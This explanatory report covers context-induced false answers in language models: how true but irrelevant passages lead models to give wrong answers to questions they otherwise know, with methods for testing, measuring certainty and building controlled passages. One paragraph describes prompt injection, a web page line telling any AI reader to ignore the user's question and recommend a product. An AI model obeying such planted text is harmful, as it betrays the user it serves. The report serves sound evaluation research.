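# Context-induced false answers in language models: testing for them, tracing their causes and preventing them

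## What a context-induced false answer is

A language model computes a probability for every possible next word in a text, and it answers a question by producing one likely word after another. It has learned many facts from its training text, so it often answers a simple factual question correctly when given only the question. A context-induced false answer is a wrong answer to a question that the model gets right on its own but wrong when other text comes before it. That text can be entirely true, such as an accurate encyclopedia excerpt.

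Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) give a small example in *Llama See, Llama Do*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta with eight billion parameters, the words "Greece is located on the continent of". The model ranks Europe first, with confidence. When "Japan is in Asia" is placed before the prompt, Asia becomes the most probable continuation. The published paper has a variant with Iraq in place of Japan, where Asia again ranks first and Europe second. Adding a true sentence about Asia's size and population, or just the word "Asia", also made Asia more probable than the question warrants, but Europe still ranked first.

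None of the added texts contains a falsehood, and none mentions Greece. Niu and colleagues count all of them as distraction. This report uses a narrower definition, in which a context-induced false answer is a wrong answer that the model gives with context when its closed-book answer is correct. Context is all the text before the answer except the question, and the closed-book answer is the one the model gives to the question alone. The sentence about Japan causes such a failure in Llama-3.1-8B, while the bare word "Asia" shifts the model toward a wrong answer without making it give one.

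Establishing the failure requires running the model twice, once with the passage and once without. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the questions each model answers correctly without context, then adds a passage and counts how often the model switches to the specific wrong answer the passage suggests, which the paper calls the lure. In the Greek example, the lure is Asia.

### Errors that look similar

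A model may give a false answer because it lacks the fact. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. No passage had displaced a correct answer, so removing text would not restore one. The researchers explain that a model cannot work out a missing birthday from a pattern, so if a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, they expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training.

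Some false answers have causes other than ignorance. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) reports that GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factorization. In a separate session, the same model denied that 13 divides 9677. Across three sets of questions, GPT-4 recognized 87% of its own false claims of this sort when they were shown to it alone, and ChatGPT recognized 67% of its own. These errors are closely related to context-induced false answers, but they followed from the model's own opening "No", whereas the cases below involve text that the model did not generate.

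A false answer can also come from a false document. If a passage gives Moscow as the capital of Germany and the question asks for the capital of Germany, a careful reader who trusted the passage would also answer Moscow. Researchers call this a knowledge conflict. Niu and colleagues distinguish their own experiments from it, because they place the same false sentence before a question about the capital of Nigeria, to which it is irrelevant. An answer copied from a false passage does strictly meet the definition above, since it disappears when the passage is removed. But the fault then lies in the source, and checking sources would catch it, though it would not catch an error caused by a true but irrelevant passage.

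Wang and colleagues say that a passage supports the right answer only if it is true and matches the scope of the question, meaning its entity, time and place. In their example, California's minimum wage was $10 an hour on January 1, 2016 and $9 a year earlier. A passage with the 2016 rate is true, but a model that answers "$10" to a question about 2015 has misapplied it. If someone edits the passage to say the rate was $10 in 2015, a model that gives the same wrong answer has trusted a false statement. Wang and colleagues use such edited passages as matched controls for the true ones.

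Prompt injection is also a separate problem. It uses hidden instructions, usually planted on purpose, in material the model reads. For example, a web page may contain a line telling any AI system that reads it to ignore the user's question and recommend a certain product. A model that complies has mistaken part of its reading material for an instruction it should follow. A context-induced false answer can instead follow a plain statement such as "Japan is in Asia", which contains no command, so a filter that looks for commands would let it through.

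### False about the world, or unfaithful to the source

Both kinds of mistake are called "hallucination", which causes confusion. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to research on machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Summarization researchers then used it for any statement that the document did not support, even a true one. As models improved and people began asking them questions without supplying a document, the word came to mean fluent text that is false about the world.

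The usual labels are factuality hallucination, for a conflict with the facts, and faithfulness hallucination, for a departure from the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the second with a summary that says the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine, when the source article says the regulator approved it in 2019. An answer can also depart from the text without conflicting with the facts. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but the model, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarization researcher might mark that reply as a hallucination, while a researcher who tests general knowledge might not.

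Liu and colleagues propose to settle such cases by stating in advance what counts as the reference world and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Every claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown relative to that choice. For example, a model might answer "Greece is in Asia" after a passage about Japan. The claim is unknown if the passage is the whole reference world, because the passage has no information about Greece, but it is false if the reference world is geography. The user asked about geography, so this is a factuality error.

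An answer can be false even when the model repeats its source exactly. In the wage example, "$10" appears in the passage, so a check that only looks for the answer in the supplied text would pass it. The answer based on the edited passage is fully faithful to it and still wrong. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) counts ignoring the supplied text as a faithfulness error, as is common, and presents a method for making models follow the text more closely. That is sensible when the text is authoritative, but Wang and colleagues point out that a model that faithfully follows a misleading passage gets the wrong answer. *Stochastic Chameleons* uses the term "irrelevant context hallucinations" for part of the problem.

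### How a model turns text into an answer

The probabilities in the Greek example are for tokens, the pieces into which a model splits text. A token may be a whole word or part of one. For Llama-3.1-8B, the name of Nigeria's capital, Abuja, begins with the token "Abu", so experimenters look at the score of "Abu" to see whether the model is about to answer correctly.

That score is a logit, a plain number that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

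probability of a token = exp(its logit) ÷ sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The relative probability of two tokens depends only on the difference between their logits. Suppose "Europe" has a logit of 18 and "Asia" one of 16. The difference of 2 makes "Europe" e², or about 7.4, times as probable as "Asia". If a passage raises the logit of "Asia" by 3, "Asia" leads by 1 and becomes about 2.7 times as probable as "Europe". The same reversal happens if the passage instead lowers the logit of "Europe" by 3. We therefore can't tell from a wrong answer alone whether the lure's logit rose or the correct answer's fell. One known cause of a rise is contextual entrainment, in which a token's logit increases merely because the token appeared earlier in the context.

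The closed-book answer comes from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Facts such as which continent a country is in are spread over the weights in a form that people cannot simply read off, rather than stored in a list. Researchers call these facts parametric knowledge. Many deployed systems add a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages that resemble the question and places them in the prompt. The model can then use facts missing from its weights. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) describes how this step also routinely delivers text that contains none of the answer. For example, a search for California's minimum wage in 2015 can easily return the page for 2016.

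Inside, Llama-3.1-8B is a stack of 32 layers. At every token position it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which starts out as a representation of that token and which each layer modifies by addition. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads, 32 in each layer and 1,024 in all, look back over earlier positions, weight them, and copy a mixture of what is there into the current one. Feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, then transform the numbers at each position separately; many accounts of how models recall facts give them a large part. Niu and colleagues write out one layer as two steps:

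stream after attention = incoming stream + sum of the outputs of all heads

stream after the layer = stream after attention + output of the MLP

After the last layer, a final operation called unembedding converts the stream at the last position into logits.

Attention is the only route between positions, so the word "Asia" in a passage can affect the token after "continent of" only through attention heads. Each component adds its output to a shared sum, so an experimenter can remove one contribution and leave the others in place, although later layers will then respond to a changed input.

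Four techniques for tracing causes use this structure. Reading intermediate predictions means applying the unembedding to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. Switching off an attention head means setting its output to zero and running the model again. Masking attention means preventing some tokens from attending to others, for example preventing the question's tokens from attending to the passage's. Patching activations means copying internal values from one run into another, for example from a run without the passage into a run with it, to see whether the model gives the right answer again.

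### A short history, 2017 to 2023

The early tests used systems that had to find the answer in a text. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) took questions about Wikipedia paragraphs and added one distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph. To write this sentence, a program altered words in the question, invented an answer of the right type and combined the two into a statement, and crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The system correctly answered John Elway from the original paragraph, but answered Jeff Dean after the researchers added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".

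Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between a system's answer and the correct one, fell from 75% to 36%. This is close to a worst case, since the procedure tried up to five sentences on each system and kept the most damaging. With one sentence chosen at random, the score of the system in the quarterback example fell from 80% to 47%, while human readers' scores fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%. The text given to the systems always contained the correct answer, so the experiment tested reading and depended little on stored facts.

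In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, Kassner and Schütze (2019) applied the test to stored facts, mainly those in BERT-large, a Google model that fills in blanks. The model's first choice for "Birds can ___" was "fly", but its first choice became "talk" when the prompt was "Talk? Birds can ___". The researchers added such misleading words only to questions that BERT-large had answered correctly without them, and this comparison defines a context-induced false answer.

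The choice of word made a large difference. On the largest group, 7,034 facts, a randomly chosen word lowered precision by 22 percentage points. A wrong answer that the model itself had ranked highly lowered it by 60 points, or by 41 when twenty neutral sentences separated that answer from the blank. These figures are a poor guide to ordinary use, because a single word with a question mark is an odd thing to put before a sentence and the most misleading words were chosen from the model's own highly ranked wrong answers. The model also had no way to decline to answer.

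In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) took 100 school mathematics problems that a model could solve with at least one of their prompting methods, and added one irrelevant sentence to each. In one problem, the task is to find Jessica's age, given that she is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years. The added sentence is about the age of Claire's father and doesn't change the answer, which is 24.

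They varied the topic, names and numbers in the added sentence to produce 58,052 versions, and tested a random sample of 4,000 on two OpenAI models of the time, Codex and GPT-3.5. Of the problems that a basic prompt had solved in their original form, no more than 18% were still solved with every type of added sentence. This criterion is strict because the sample held about 40 versions of each problem, and a single wrong answer meant the problem failed. The added sentences caused more errors when they shared words with the problem, but the size of the numbers in them hardly mattered.

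Newer models still have this weakness. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found it again in mathematics problems with tightly controlled distractors. Models trained to reason at length before answering do better, but they still lose 14 to 20 points to distractors in *DAGGER* (2026). *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) also measured clear losses in Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro.

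## Checking that the model knows the answer and how sure it is

One correct answer to a question asked without a passage is weak evidence that a model knows the fact, because the model may have guessed. If it guesses differently when a tester puts a passage before the question, the tester will wrongly attribute the change to the passage. A test for context-induced false answers therefore has to begin by finding questions that the model repeatedly answers correctly without any passage.

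### How much luck a single run can hide

An invented example shows the size of the problem. A multiple-choice test has 959 questions, each with four substantive options, which leaves aside any option such as "not enough information". A model knows 300 of the answers, guesses at random on the other 659 and never abstains. A quarter of the guesses succeed:

659 × 1/4 ≈ 165

The model gets about 465 questions right, and 165 of these, or 35%, are luck.

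Suppose the tester now adds a passage that has no effect, and the model guesses again. About 124 of the 165 lucky answers turn wrong, so the passage appears to have caused errors on 27% of the "known" answers. About 41 of the new guesses match the lure by chance, which gives a lure rate of 9% for a harmless passage.

Wang and colleagues' *MisleadQA* requires a correct answer under three independent option orders, which removes most of this error. A model guessing at random gets all three right with probability 1/64, which leaves about 10 lucky answers among 310. The harmless passage would then appear to make only 2.5% of the 310 wrong.

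That calculation assumes that each guess is independent of the last. The tester can catch a model that always picks the first option by putting the correct option in a different position each time, but this won't catch a model that always picks the most famous name. Partial knowledge can also help a model pass. If it can rule out two of the four options on every question it doesn't know, about 82 of the 659 will pass all three rounds. Asking the question without options catches some of these cases, since the model must then produce the answer itself.

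### A procedure for finding stable answers

For questions without options, the usual check is to sample several answers. A model can answer greedily, which means taking the most probable token at every step, or it can draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. In random draws, the probabilities depend on a setting called temperature, by which the model divides every logit before applying softmax. In the earlier example, "Europe" has a logit of 18 and "Asia" one of 16. If we ignore all other tokens, at a temperature of 1 the model draws "Europe" 88% of the time, and five draws in a row are all correct 53% of the time. At 0.5 the gap between the logits doubles, so the model draws "Europe" 98% of the time, and five in a row are correct 91% of the time. A low temperature therefore makes the check easier to pass.

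The test should also check whether the model's answer depends on how the question is worded. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) took questions that two open-weight models had answered wrongly and asked them again in up to 30 paraphrases, with different instructions and sampling settings. They sorted the errors by whether any variant produced the correct answer. Sorting with ten paraphrases agreed well with sorting with all 30 (about 0.8, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), so ten is a reasonable number.

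Their rule for counting an answer as accessible is too generous for a before-and-after test, however. When the instructions didn't invite the models to admit doubt, 62% of the errors had at least one variant that produced the right answer. But for the median question in that group, only 17% of the paraphrases worked on Gemma 3 12B and 13% on Llama 3.1 8B. A model that is right on four phrasings out of 30 will often be wrong whether or not there is a passage. The stricter procedure is as follows:

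1. Ask each question once greedily and at least five times with random sampling, in the format that the later test will use.
2. Ask it in about ten phrasings that add no hints.
3. If it has options, ask it in at least three orders, with the correct option in a different position each time.
4. Keep the question only if every answer is correct.
5. Run the kept questions once more without a passage and count the errors.

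About nineteen runs per question are enough for the first three steps, because not every sample has to be combined with every phrasing and order. The last step is needed because choosing questions the model answered correctly favors lucky runs, so some will fail in a fresh run even with nothing added. That failure rate is the baseline for measuring the effect of a passage. The procedure also discards questions whose answers the model only half knows, where a passage might do the most damage, so the results will describe only facts the model knows well.

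### Separating ignorance from error

Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, built their test around this distinction. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended it into a framework whose two axes are whether the model knows the answer and how certain it is of what it says. Both papers use the open-weight models Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, with trivia questions from TriviaQA and real search queries from Natural Questions.

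To check what the model knew, the researchers showed it three solved examples and collected one greedy answer and five samples at a temperature of 0.5. A question counted as known if all six answers matched the reference answer exactly, and as unknown if none did. For Llama-3.1-8B, 66% of the TriviaQA questions and 31% of the Natural Questions counted as known, and the other two models were within four points of these figures. Under 6% of questions had only some matching answers, probably in part because the low temperature makes the samples resemble the greedy answer.

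The researchers then asked the known questions again after a different opening text:

- **Truthful.** One of ten instructions to give accurate, factual answers.
- **Persona.** One of ten requests in the voice of some character, such as a hesitant speaker who wonders if the model could help with some really tough questions.
- **Alice and Bob.** A story about two students preparing for a hard test of general knowledge. Alice is the smarter one. There are four questions, most students get at most three right, and two are enough to pass. Guessing is better than leaving a blank. Alice will ask the questions and Bob will try his best. The text contains deliberate misspellings, such as "guss".
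- **Realistic.** One of ten prompts that resemble ordinary use, for example an instruction to answer concisely and not to speculate. Human raters judged prompts of this kind to be neutral.
- **Snowballing.** Three questions with false answers, such as "Helium" for the element with the symbol H. Only the 2024 paper has this setting.

The table gives the percentage of known questions that each opening turned into errors.

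| Opening text | Gemma, TriviaQA | Llama, TriviaQA | Mistral, TriviaQA | Gemma, Natural Questions | Llama, Natural Questions | Mistral, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 3.7 | 5.2 | 4.9 | 7.1 | 10.6 | 9.2 |
| Truthful | 4.0 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| Persona | 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 9.0 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 13.9 | 12.3 |
| Snowballing | 15.9 | 10.6 | 18.3 | 23.5 | 15.7 | 21.8 |

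A model can give a wrong answer even when the prompt asks it to be accurate. Llama-3.1-8B correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal during the knowledge check, but switched to the Arctic fox after an instruction to be truthful and "meticulously accurate".

The story about Alice and Bob adds few errors. It raises the error rate above that of the Realistic prompts by 0.5 to 1.4 percentage points on TriviaQA and by 1.9 to 3.3 points on Natural Questions. The Realistic prompts, the closest thing to a baseline here, already account for most of the errors, and only the false examples in the Snowballing setting add many more. The new prompts also contain one solved example where the knowledge check had three, which may explain part of the drop in accuracy. Another problem with the story is that it casts the model as the weaker student, so a wrong answer could be a plausible continuation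 of the text.

Different models get different questions wrong, even when they know the answers. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues scored the overlap between two models' lists of questions from 0 (nothing shared) to 1 (identical). The lists of questions each model knew overlapped at about 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.64 on Natural Questions. Among the questions both models knew, the lists of those they got wrong overlapped at only 0.09 to 0.16. Questions that cause errors in one model are therefore of little use for testing another, and testers have to repeat the knowledge check for every model.

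### Measuring certainty

The text of a wrong answer doesn't show how close the model came to giving the right one. If the wrong answer has a probability of 0.35 and the correct one 0.33, a slight change may reverse their order, and a system that abstains at low probabilities would withhold the answer. The same system would let through a wrong answer with a probability of 0.98.

The simplest measure of certainty is the probability of the answer's first token. A variant uses the gap between the two most probable first tokens. Both require access to the model's probabilities, and both can mislead when a correct answer can be written in several ways. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model split about half of its probability among "Saint", "St" and "C", none of which had more than 0.25.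 The most probable token was "Mos", the start of a different answer, with 0.31. A tester who looked only at the top token would see a wrong answer with low confidence and miss that the model gave the correct answer more probability overall.

Agreement between samples avoids this problem. The tester draws, say, ten answers, and a second model groups those that mean the same thing, so that "St Basil's" and "Saint Basil's Cathedral" count as one. Semantic entropy turns the groups into a number:

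semantic entropy ≈ −(1/C) × sum of log(probability of group) over all C groups

The result is 0 if every answer has the same meaning and 0.69 if the answers split evenly between two meanings. The formula gives each group the same weight, so a 90% to 10% split scores 1.20, more than an even split, even though more of the answers agree. Ordinary entropy weights each group by its probability and gives 0.33 for that split, so scores from the two formulas are not comparable.

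### False answers given with high certainty

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, applied all three measures to errors on known questions. They used the Alice and Bob story and a new opening in which a child asks for help with a big school project. For each measure, they chose the cutoff with the fewest wrong answers above it and right answers below it. They first balanced the numbers of right and wrong answers, which makes the cutoff stricter, so fewer errors count as certain.

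Between 10% and 40% of the errors still exceeded the cutoff. *HACK* repeated the analysis with 56 realistic prompts and found that 9% to 43% did. Instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, were more confident when wrong. After the child's request, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of 0.5 or higher, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's errors had a probability of 0.9 or higher. The instruction-tuned version had correctly named Scholastic as a publisher of *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, but after the child's request it answered "J.K. Rowling" with a probability of 0.99.

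Automatic scoring inflates these figures somewhat. The researchers threw out 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because the answer might have been a variant of the correct one, but doubtful cases remain. They list six confident errors. In one, the question asks for the term for the number of species in an area, and the model answers "species richness" where the reference answer is "biodiversity". In another, the model names Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space* where the reference answer is June Lockhart, but Parker played the mother in the 2018 remake. When the researchers checked *HACK*'s scoring by hand, they found one correct answer marked wrong among 40 randomly chosen errors, so the problem is probably small overall. It may be larger among confident errors, since a model is more likely to be confident when its answer is right.

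People often take a model's certainty as a sign of reliability, which Simhi and colleagues say is dangerous in fields such as medicine and law. The finding means that a tester can't assume a model will keep a highly certain closed-book answer in a new context, or that a highly certain later answer is correct.

### Facts that a model knows but does not apply

These experiments used fairly small models. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, found a related failure in four leading models of early 2026. Each of their 2,925 questions describes a scientist in terms that fit two similar people, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. In an illustration from the paper, the choices are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the question describes a physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. The correct answer is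 Fermi, but a model may still choose Einstein.

For each question, the researchers also asked directly about the deciding fact, once for each scientist. They could then count the wrong choices a model made despite answering both direct questions correctly.

| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong choices, all questions | Both direct answers correct | Wrong choices when both are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
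| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.9% | 76.3% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.2% | 86.3% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 79.3% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.5% | 97.1% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.2% | 97.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.8% | 85.5% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 10.3% | 87.0% | 6.3% |

In six of the eight rows, more than half the wrong choices came from questions where both direct answers were correct. When the researchers supplied the two scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors and the worst made 3.4%, so the models could evidently compare two people when given the facts. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot, GPT a little and Gemini not at all. Gemini's low error rates deserve some caution because a Gemini model helped write the questions.

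Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to strong associations from training, such as the one between relativity and Einstein. They tested the simplest version of this idea, that models prefer the more famous name, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. Any associations causing the errors would therefore have to be more specific, for example between a person and a particular prize, and the researchers could not observe them in closed models.

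These answers expose a weakness in the knowledge check, although they are not strictly context-induced false answers, because the misleading description is part of the question. A model may answer correctly when asked for a fact in one form and fail when it has to use the same fact in another, so the closed-book question should have exactly the same form as the question that will follow the passage.

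Certainty measures were little help in finding these errors. Hu and colleagues tested semantic entropy on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using only questions for which the model had the facts. The measure rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as less certain than a randomly chosen right one 52% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

### Whether the model knew the answer at all

A skeptic can object that a model never knew Greenland's national animal if it switches its answer from the polar bear to the Arctic fox when its instructions change. The two answers may have been nearly tied, and the format of the knowledge check may have happened to favor the right one six times.

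Errors on known questions are easier to correct than errors on unknown ones. In 2024, Simhi and colleagues added another request for factual answers before the prompt, which corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known questions, depending on the model and setting, but at most 3.2% of those on unknown ones. In *HACK* they used steering, which changes the model's internal values while it runs. They calculated the difference between the average values for correct answers and for wrong ones, and added it to the output of 48 attention heads. On TriviaQA this corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the other errors. Neither method gives the model the correct answer, so the model must already have held some of the answers it recovered.

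This evidence is weaker than it looks because the known questions were chosen for having the correct answer as the model's top answer under a very similar prompt. Almost any small change should therefore restore that answer more often than on a question where it never appeared. The same pattern would occur if the correct and false answers were nearly tied.

The confident errors are harder to explain as near ties between answers, because a near tie should show up as low certainty. They also recur across prompts. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that Llama-3.1-8B made on TriviaQA after the child's request with those it made after the Alice and Bob story. Errors that were confident by token probability overlapped by 27%, against about 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. The least confident errors overlapped by 18%, so they weren't just noise either.

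Yeom and colleagues checked whether models gave the correct answer substantial probability when they answered wrongly. Across nine instruction-tuned models, the first tokens of the correct answer had a combined probability of at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, and the share rose with model size. In about 80% of these cases, the model began with a correct first token and then continued incorrectly, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". These cases are weak evidence that the model knew the answer, because it can assign probability to "Adam" without knowing that the answer is Adam Smith. The cases where the model chose a different first token are better evidence, and they make up 3% to 10% of all errors.

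Kim and colleagues concede that nobody can verify from the outside whether a model has a piece of knowledge, so they define knowledge by behavior. A test for context-induced false answers can do the same. If a model answers a question correctly across samples, phrasings and option orders, and again in a fresh run, but answers incorrectly once a passage is added, the passage caused the error, even if the model knew the fact only weakly.

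## Choosing and building the passages

Once a tester has a list of questions that a model reliably answers correctly, they need to write several passages for each one, differing from one another in as few respects as possible. Suppose a model changes its answer from "$9" to "$10" after a sentence about the minimum wage in another year is added. With only that one misleading passage, the tester couldn't tell whether the cause was the number 10, the sentence's resemblance to the question, or just the presence of extra text.

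### Five passages for one question

The earlier wage example can use the question "What was the basic state minimum wage in California on January 1, 2015?" The California Department of Industrial Relations' *History of California Minimum Wage* lists a rate of $9.00 from July 1, 2014, with no change until January 1, 2016, when it rose to $10.00. The correct answer is therefore $9.00, and the 2016 rate can serve as the lure.

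| Kind | Passage | True? | About California on January 1, 2015? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | On January 1, 2015, the basic state minimum wage in California was $9.00 per hour. | Yes | Yes |
| False | On January 1, 2015, the basic state minimum wage in California was $10.00 per hour. | No | Yes |
| Out-of-scope | On January 1, 2016, the basic state minimum wage in California was $10.00 per hour. | Yes | No |
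| Irrelevant | A steel spring shortens under a heavy load and returns to its shape once released. | Yes | No |
| Random word | Umbrella. | Neither | No |

The three wage sentences follow a template that Wang and colleagues use for state minimum wages. *The Intrusion Pathway* uses the same five kinds of passage and finds that they shift the correct answer's logit by very different amounts. Its random word is "Calculator", which suits a question about Germany's capital but would be a poor choice for a question about wages, because people associate calculators with numbers.

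The gold passage checks whether the model can use a passage at all. If a model answers correctly on its own and wrongly after the gold passage, misleading content is not the cause. The false passage differs from the gold one only in the amount, so it measures how readily the model accepts a wrong answer in place of the one it remembers. The out-of-scope passage gives the same lure for a different year, so a model that takes the year into account should ignore the lure. The irrelevant sentence contains no wage, place, date or number, so it isolates the effect of coherent text on another subject. The random word makes no statement, so it tests whether any odd token in the prompt is enough to cause errors.

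The false passage and the out-of-scope one differ in two properties, because changing 2015 to 2016 makes the sentence true and also stops it applying to the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two would take a passage that is both false and out-of-scope, which their dataset lacks. Such a passage is easy to write from California's records. The rate on January 1, 2014 was still $8.00, so a sentence that gives $10.00 for that date is false, contains the same lure and is also one year away from the target. If a model knows the 2014 and 2016 rates and follows this sentence as often as the true one about 2016, the truth of a passage has little effect on the model's answers.

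The tester also has to decide in advance which answer counts as correct after a false passage. *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (Shaier, Hunter and von der Wense, 2024) argues that a relevant passage should always take priority over what a model has stored, because the world changes. By that standard, "$10.00" is the right response to the false passage, but a test for context-induced false answers counts it as an error.

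### Keeping the passages comparable

To make a false passage, Wang and colleagues take the gold passage, replace every expression of the correct answer with the lure, and change nothing else. If the gold passage contained "$9.00" and "nine dollars", both would have to be replaced. Shaier and colleagues note in their survey that swapping names can break a sentence's grammar. Swapping numbers can too. If "a $9.00 rate" becomes "a $8.00 rate", the model may be reacting to the grammatical error.

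Out-of-scope passages from real documents rarely differ from the gold passage in only one word. One of Wang and colleagues' questions asks for the population of Adams Township in Clinton County, Ohio. The out-of-scope passage describes the Adams Township in Coshocton County, but it also has "twenty-two townships" where the gold passage has "thirteen". The different number probably does no harm, but the tester still has to rule out its effect.

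Length and shared vocabulary need limits too. For one group of questions, Wang and colleagues limit the longest of the gold, false and out-of-scope passages to 1.35 times as many words as the shortest, and to at most 25 more words. They also require the out-of-scope passage to overlap with the question no more than the other two do. One of their measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both together. Without small words such as "what" and "the", the California question has eight distinct words, counting "1" and "2015". The gold passage contains all eight and three more, so its similarity is 8/11, or 0.73. The out-of-scope passage has 2016 in place of 2015 and scores 7/12, or 0.58, so a closer match in wording can't explain any errors it causes.

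Irrelevant passages need a filter, because an encyclopedia paragraph picked at random may mention the subject or the answer. *The Intrusion Pathway* rejects a paragraph if it contains any of the following:

- the subject of the question or its correct answer;
- another subject or answer of the same type, such as another country or capital in a question about capitals;
- a word close in meaning to the answer, which the researchers define as a cosine similarity above 0.5 between the two words' GloVe vectors, lists of numbers derived from the company that words keep.

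For the California question, the filter would have to remove every paragraph that names a US state or a wage. Matching parts of words also creates false alarms, since the "9" in $9.00 matches the year 1997. The simplest solution is to reject any paragraph that contains a digit, since encyclopedias have plenty without one.

A filtered paragraph still adds about a hundred tokens to the prompt, so comparing it with no passage mixes the effect of its content with the effect of its length. *The Intrusion Pathway* therefore also compares passages with neutral filler, bland text of exactly the same number of tokens. In the attention heads under study, the apparent loss of support for the correct answer was much smaller against filler, although the heads still promoted words from the passage. The researchers also tried passages of 1 to 300 tokens and found that the correct answer's logit fell with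 length until about 50 tokens and then leveled off, so a test of this effect doesn't need long paragraphs.

The tester should also choose irrelevant passages before seeing the model's answers. *The Intrusion Pathway* repeated its analysis with sentences chosen because they did the most damage, sentences chosen at random, and one fixed sentence for every question. The same model components were involved each time, but the amount of damage depended on how the sentences were chosen.

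### Scoring how strongly a passage distracts

Early work compared broad classes of passages. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, asked questions such as where the basketball player Julius Erving was born. An unrelated passage described another man's house in Baltimore, while a related one described a game Erving played there. On one set of questions, GPT-4 Turbo switched from its earlier answer to the one suggested by the passage 8.2% of the time after unrelated passages and 15.0% after related ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate rose from 5.5% to 22.5%, partly because it expressed uncertainty much less often. A model wrote the related passages and made some of them up, so these figures don't measure the effect of true statements.

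Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, replaced the classes with a score for each passage. They give a model a question and a passage that does not answer it. The prompt tells the model to use only the passage, and to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the answer isn't there. The score is

distracting effect = 1 − probability of "NO-RESPONSE", given the question and the passage

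To score a passage without generating any text, the researchers put "NO-RESPONSE" at the end of the prompt, as if the model had already replied. They then run the model once and record the probability it gives to the first token of that reply. If the probability is 0.03, the passage scores 0.97.

This score measures failure to abstain, not the lure rate. A model that disobeys the prompt and answers correctly from memory also gets a high score. Amiraz and colleagues argue that this would affect all passages for a question about equally, so the score can still rank them. That is reasonable for most of their models, but Falcon-3-3B often answered regardless of the passage, and most of its scores were near the maximum.

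They collected passages for 4,700 questions in several ways, after excluding any passage that contained the correct answer or that a separate model judged to imply it. Standard search took the highest-ranked Wikipedia passage that remained, with or without a second model to rerank the top 20 results. Answer-skewed search looked for text close to the question but far from its answer. It represents both as vectors and searches with

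search vector = question vector − λ × answer vector

The researchers set λ to 1 because 0.5 gave nearly the same results as standard search, while 2 gave results that drifted off topic and scored only 0.08 on average.

They also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write four kinds of passage. Their prompts give an example of each for a question about which city the Petronas Towers are in (Kuala Lumpur). The related-topic passage is about a travel agency that sells tickets to the towers and has its main offices in Rome. The hypothetical passage describes how planners considered the nearby city of Petaling Jaya. The negation states that the towers are not in Petaling Jaya, and in the uncertain statement a celebrity guesses that they are. The table shows how often each method produced a question's highest-scoring passage on Llama-3.1-8B, counting scores within 0.01 as ties.

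| Method | Best or tied for best | Sole best |
|---|---|---|
| Standard search, reranked | 52.0% | 8.1% |
| Standard search | 41.3% | 4.4% |
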